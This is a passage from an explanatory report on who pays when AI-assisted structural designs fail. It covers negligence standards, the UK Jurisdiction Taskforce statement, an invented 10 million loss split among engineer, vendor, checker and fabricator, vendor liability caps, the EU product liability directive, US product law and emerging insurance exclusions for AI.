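The overall figures are also inconclusive. The share of buildings with a serious defect rose from 39 per cent in 2021 to 53 per cent in 2023, and was the same in 2025. Insurance News' *Watchdog sees 'promising findings' in NSW strata survey* notes that the 2021 survey did not give managers a list of serious defects, so the rise may come from a better questionnaire.

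The reforms also cost money. Builders' groups told the parliamentary committee that the rules were complex and expensive. The former building commissioner, David Chandler, replied with a developer's figures for a project with 280 badly built bathrooms. The developer had saved about A$1,500 on each bathroom by cutting corners, then spent A$15,000 on each to repair them before completion. Chandler said the same repair would cost A$35,000 once people had moved in. The example shows that preventing a defect can be much cheaper than repairing it, but it doesn't show how many defects the declarations prevent. The Audit Office of NSW's *Building regulation* describes a review planned for 2026–27 of how well agencies are carrying out the reforms.

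The main argument for the other practices is that they seem plausible. The golden thread has applied to new projects only since October 2023, and there seem to be no figures comparing defects with and without it. The AI Engineer's logs helped its team answer questions, but one project can't show that logs prevent errors. CROSS has published more than 1,000 reports, yet Livesey says the same themes, including poor checking and gaps in competence, have recurred for 20 years. The scheme may still have prevented mistakes, since nobody knows how many engineers avoided one after reading a report.

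Hashes and software logs are cheap enough to adopt without waiting for better evidence. Audits take up experts' time, so evidence that they work matters more. New South Wales could improve its evidence by adding a random sample to the audits it selects by risk. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen designs failed, the state could estimate that between about 13 and 29 per cent of all declared designs would fail. Repeating the sample each year would show whether designs were improving, and recording which ones came from AI pipelines would let the state compare them directly with conventional work.

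## Who pays after a failure

The records that show who checked a design often become evidence in a claim for money. After a failure, the owner wants the repairs paid for, and anyone who was hurt wants compensation. Licence discipline, such as the Hyatt Regency engineers faced, doesn't provide money for either. How much each firm pays depends on its fault, its contracts and whether its insurance covers the work.

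### What makes a designer negligent

To win a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the designer owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused a loss that the law compensates. A client can usually sue for breach of contract as well, but under most design contracts the designer promises only the same reasonable skill and care. If the designer met that standard, a design can therefore be wrong without anyone having to pay for the resulting loss.

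The US law firm Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI revolution* (2025) explains that the standard of care compares designers with competent colleagues, not with what the best available technology could have achieved. Following building codes and accepted practice is often enough to meet it, even if a safer method existed. Manufacturers can face a tougher test in product liability cases, where courts may consider what was feasible even if no one in the industry was doing it.

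In England and many US states, claimants who have no contract with the designer usually can't recover damages in negligence for pure economic loss, which is financial loss without any injury or damage to other property. If a later owner pays to strengthen a weak beam before it breaks, the cost is pure economic loss. The rule doesn't prevent a visitor injured by the beam from claiming for the injury.

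### Too much reliance on AI, or too little

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement in July 2026 on how English law applies to harm from AI. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce concluded that existing contract and negligence law can settle most disputes. AI is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and a firm can't be vicariously liable for it as it can for an employee. But the firm can be liable if an employee uses AI negligently. The statement doesn't bind the courts, though judges will probably consider it.

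*Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) lists ways professionals could be negligent, including choosing an unsuitable model, not testing it and not validating its output. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which covers the taskforce's earlier draft, says that failing to disclose the use of AI will often be a breach of duty in itself. This is stricter than NSPE's opinion, which generally left disclosure to the contract.

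The taskforce also says that professionals could be negligent for *not* using AI. Its test, quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, is whether a reasonable professional of similar rank and specialism should have used AI in that situation. Courts would consider guidance from professional bodies and expert evidence on what competent colleagues do. Vos had predicted such claims in a March 2024 speech.

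The law firm Clark Hill argues this more strongly, warning US designers that refusing to use AI may soon be like refusing to use computer-aided design. The firm relies partly on an Iowa product liability case, although it acknowledges that a different standard applies to professionals. A better precedent is the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, in which a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the court rejected the excuse that few tug owners supplied them.

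This argument is still weak for AI that generates designs. Most British architects' practices don't yet use AI for technical design, so a court could hardly find that every competent designer does. The argument is stronger for narrow checking tools, such as a program that lists every joint that has no calculation, because these tools cost little and an engineer can easily confirm their results.

Even then, the claimant would have to prove that the tool would probably have caught the error. If tests showed that it found only 40 per cent of such omissions, the claim should normally fail. At present, engineers take a much greater legal risk by sealing unchecked AI output than by designing a building without AI.

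Following professional guidance reduces both risks but doesn't remove them. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* points out that English courts can reject even a professional consensus if it isn't logical. An engineer who met every requirement in a licensing board's brief guidance on AI could still lose in court.

It is unclear whether any court has ruled on an AI-produced engineering design. *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, published in July 2026 by the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court, noted that few AI liability cases of any kind had reached the courts. Construction disputes also often end in private arbitration or a confidential settlement.

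The clearest English rulings concern lawyers. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau cites *Ayinde v Haringey*, which confirmed that lawyers must check AI-generated research against authoritative sources. ICAS's *AI in practice* describes a junior solicitor who used AI-generated wording in correspondence with a court. When the court challenged the wording, the solicitor used the AI tool again to write an explanation. An engineer would make the same mistake by asking a pipeline whether a calculation it left out matters.

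### Dividing a loss of 10 million

Suppose an AI pipeline designs the steel frame of an office building and reports that every connection is strong enough, but it never checked one type of joint. An inspector discovers the weakness shortly before the building opens. Nobody is hurt, but the repairs and lost rent cost the owner 10 million. In this invented case, a court finds four parties at fault:

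- **Engineer, 40 per cent:** did not compare the list of joints with the list of calculations.
- **Vendor, 30 per cent:** knew that the program skipped some joints, but let it report that all of them had passed.
- **Checker, 20 per cent:** had agreed to check the connections and missed this type.
- **Fabricator, 10 per cent:** noticed that the joint had no calculation and didn't ask for one.

Judges set these percentages by considering how serious each party's fault was and how much it contributed to the loss. They use no formula, and another judge could easily move 10 percentage points, or 1 million, from one firm to another.

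Each of the four could have prevented the loss, so the owner can use the ordinary test of causation by showing that the loss would not have happened without that party's mistake. The test is harder to meet if several small errors each weaken a structure and none alone was enough to cause the failure. Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts couldn't then hold a party liable for having "materially contributed to the damage".

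The rules on collecting the money also vary by place. Under joint and several liability, the general rule in England and in some US states, the owner can collect the full 10 million from any one liable party, which then has to recover the others' shares from them. Under proportionate liability, which applies to many such claims in Australia and in other US states, each party owes the owner only its own share. If all four can pay, each ends up paying its own share under either rule.

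### What the vendor's liability cap changes

Software vendors commonly state in their licences that they do not promise the program is fit for any particular purpose, and they often limit their total liability to roughly what the customer paid in a year. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that the contract between an AI provider and its user will often determine who carries the risk. English courts can strike out unreasonable limits in standard terms, and a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, but courts will usually uphold a cap that two businesses have negotiated.

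Suppose the engineer accepted a licence that caps the vendor's liability at 100,000. The owner never signed the licence, but often couldn't sue the vendor for pure economic loss anyway. For simplicity, the table shows the vendor paying 100,000 in total under either rule. The table's figures are in millions.

| Party | Fault shares alone | With the cap, if the owner collects everything from the engineer | With the cap, if each party owes only its own share |
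|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 4.0 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Vendor | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Checker | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fabricator | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Owner | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |

Under joint and several liability, the engineer pays the 2.9 million of the vendor's share that exceeds the cap. The engineer had the authority to reject the design and could have prevented the whole loss by comparing two lists, but the court had already counted that failure in the engineer's 40 per cent. The extra 2.9 million is for a fault in software that the engineer couldn't repair.

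Under proportionate liability, the owner bears the 2.9 million. This is harder to justify, because the owner had neither the calculations nor the expertise to notice that one was missing. The owner had already paid for two checks, although it could have paid for a more thorough one.

The cap also gives the vendor less reason to fix the program. Suppose adding the missing check would cost 200,000, and without it there is a one in five chance of a loss like this. With no cap, the vendor would pay 0.2 × 3 million = 600,000 on average, so the repair is worth making. With the cap, the average falls to 0.2 × 100,000 = 20,000, and the vendor saves money by leaving the program as it is, unless it fears losing customers.

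An engineer with enough bargaining power should ask the vendor for a higher liability cap, ideally one that matches the vendor's insurance. A cap of 2 million would reduce the engineer's payment from 6.9 million to 5 million. Engineers can also negotiate a net contribution clause with the owner, which limits their liability to their fair share, assuming the other liable parties pay theirs. But this moves the remaining loss to the owner.

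An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. The owner might ask the engineer to indemnify it against any AI error, whether or not the engineer was negligent, or to guarantee that the building will be fit for its purpose. Both promises are risky for engineers because their insurance commonly excludes liability beyond reasonable skill and care.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

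A vendor in Europe can't rely on a liability cap against someone its product injures. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't negligent, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, before a correction in May 2026). A pipeline already on sale will probably stay under the old rules until the vendor substantially modifies it.

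Only people, not companies, have a right to compensation, although an insurer that has paid an injured person may be able to claim in their place. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Several rules make it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The European Union gives the example of a claimant who might otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Good logs would help a vendor rebut such a presumption.

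A manufacturer that designs a product to be capable of developing unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This deals with part of the problem Matthias raised with his self-adjusting lift, because the victim can receive compensation even if no person was at fault. An engineer's failure to check the design does not reduce what the vendor owes the victim, though national law may let the vendor recover some of the money from the engineer.

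Most of the losses in the office example would fall outside the directive:

| Loss | Would the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A visitor's injury when a joint fails | Yes |
| A resident's furniture, crushed by the same failure | Yes |
| Damage to a company's office building | No, because the owner is a company and uses the building only for business |
| Strengthening a joint before it fails | No, because this is pure economic loss |
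| Rent lost during repairs to the offices | No, for the same reason |

The directive therefore covers none of the 10 million in the example. The owner would have to rely on contracts and national negligence law, where the vendor's cap may still apply.

It is also unclear how the rules apply to a drawing. The directive treats software as a product but excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. A vendor could argue that its program only supplied information, which an engineer then chose to use. That argument would be weaker if the pipeline also produced the cutting files for the fabricator's machines, because the directive expressly counts digital manufacturing files as products. But the pipeline is software, and a court may well decide that skipping a safety check is a defect in the program, whatever form its output takes.

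An engineer's advice is a service, so the directive doesn't normally make engineers liable without fault. But its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. An engineering firm that builds its own AI design pipeline could therefore become liable as a manufacturer, while a firm that licenses a similar one would not.

Time limits will matter more for buildings than for most products. The right to compensation generally ends 10 years after the defective product reached the market. If a vendor releases a pipeline in 2027, an engineer uses it in 2029 and the building opens in 2031, a claim against the vendor would expire in 2037, when the building is six years old. A substantial update to the pipeline before the engineer used it would start a new period. The limit is longer for injuries that take years to appear, but the longer limit wouldn't apply to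 somebody hurt in a sudden collapse in 2040.

Member states must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. By August 2025, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so and eight other countries had published bills, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. Most of these laws and bills let a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland's bill does not, which could make Finland a better place to sue over unpredictable AI.

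Britain has left the European Union and has no equivalent rule for standalone software. According to CMS, Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes liability without fault if an AI system is part of a tangible product.

### Software as a product in the United States

American law has no single rule on who pays, because product liability is mostly state law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, defines products mainly as tangible goods but lets courts extend the rules to similar things.

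In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because they are technical tools. It also suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot Character.AI to proceed where they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas it expressed.

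By this reasoning, a pipeline that skips a joint is more like a faulty chart than a bad book. The vendor could reply that a pilot has to trust a chart during a flight, whereas a licensed engineer has time to check a design before sealing it. Even if the owner won this argument, product liability in most states doesn't cover pure economic loss, so who pays the 10 million would again depend largely on contracts.

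### What insurers will cover

Few engineering firms could pay 6.9 million themselves, so the owner depends on the engineer's professional indemnity insurance, which Americans also call professional liability or errors and omissions (E&O) insurance. It covers claims that the firm was negligent in its professional work. Contractors and fabricators also carry general liability insurance, which covers injuries and damage to other people's property.

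The best-documented change is to general liability insurance. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition covers any "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. A pipeline built on a language model clearly fits, but a conventional structural solver doesn't, because it isn't trained on data.

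*What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, warns that the exclusion may apply even if AI was only one of several causes. If a bracket made from AI-generated shop drawings fell on a visitor, the fabricator's insurer might refuse the claim even if a welder's mistake had also contributed. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) notes that other types of policy may still cover some AI losses.

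Evidence about professional indemnity insurance is more limited, and much of it comes from people who sell or advise on policies. Fenwick's *End Silent AI* reports that insurers are replacing policies that don't mention AI with ones that expressly cover it or, more often, exclude it. Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through professional as well as general liability policies.

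*E&O Coverage and AI Design Work* (2026), a press release from the Texas broker Risk Specialty Group, names Berkley, Hamilton and Philadelphia as insurers that have excluded AI from some professional liability products. Brokers gain business when firms worry about their cover, so an engineer has reason to check the policy itself. The podcast *AI, E&O and the 2026 Renewal Trap Facing Design Firms* says that most professional liability policies in force still cover AI-assisted design, because they insure against negligence whatever tool the engineer used. Both accounts could be true if insurers are adding exclusions as policies come up for renewal.

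Insurers are also looking more closely at how firms use AI. Law360's *Architects Face Liability Risks Over AI Design Reliance* reports that AI is changing how insurers judge architects' risk. Hughes-Williams and Brain expect insurers to ask professional firms how they use AI and what checks they have in place. If a firm answers incorrectly, its insurer can reduce or refuse a payment in some circumstances. An engineering firm should therefore list the AI features in its software, including any in familiar programs, before it answers.

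The ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a US trade body for engineering companies, published the most detailed study of these risks for engineering firms, *Leading Through AI Risk*, in August 2026. It draws on 21 interviews with engineering firms, public clients, software vendors, AI consultants, licensing officials, and insurance and legal specialists. All these groups agreed that engineers remain responsible for their work however they use AI. One public client said, "I care whether the answer is right," and didn't mind whether engineers used AI.

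The legal and insurance specialists told the ACEC Research Institute that liability comes from poor professional practice, not from AI itself. This describes negligence fairly, but it leaves out ways a careful engineer could still lose money, such as guaranteeing a result or having an insurance policy that excludes AI. The institute deliberately chose people with experience of AI, so their agreement doesn't show what the whole profession thinks.

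A couple of participants said some clients were adding AI clauses to engineering contracts, for instance on disclosure, approval and confidentiality. A couple also said litigation over AI-assisted engineering was beginning. Participants generally advised firms to record the reasons for their engineering decisions, without trying to document every exchange with an AI tool. The institute recommends that firms review their contracts, and reassess their insurance as they use more AI.

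Firms should do this before each renewal, because professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, regardless of when the firm did the work. If an engineer used AI on a design in 2025 and the insurer adds a broad AI exclusion in 2027, a claim in 2028 could be uninsured even though the engineer had full cover when sealing the drawings. In the office example, joint and several liability would then let the owner pursue the checker and fabricator for whatever the engineer couldn't pay, but under proportionate liability the owner would bear that loss too.
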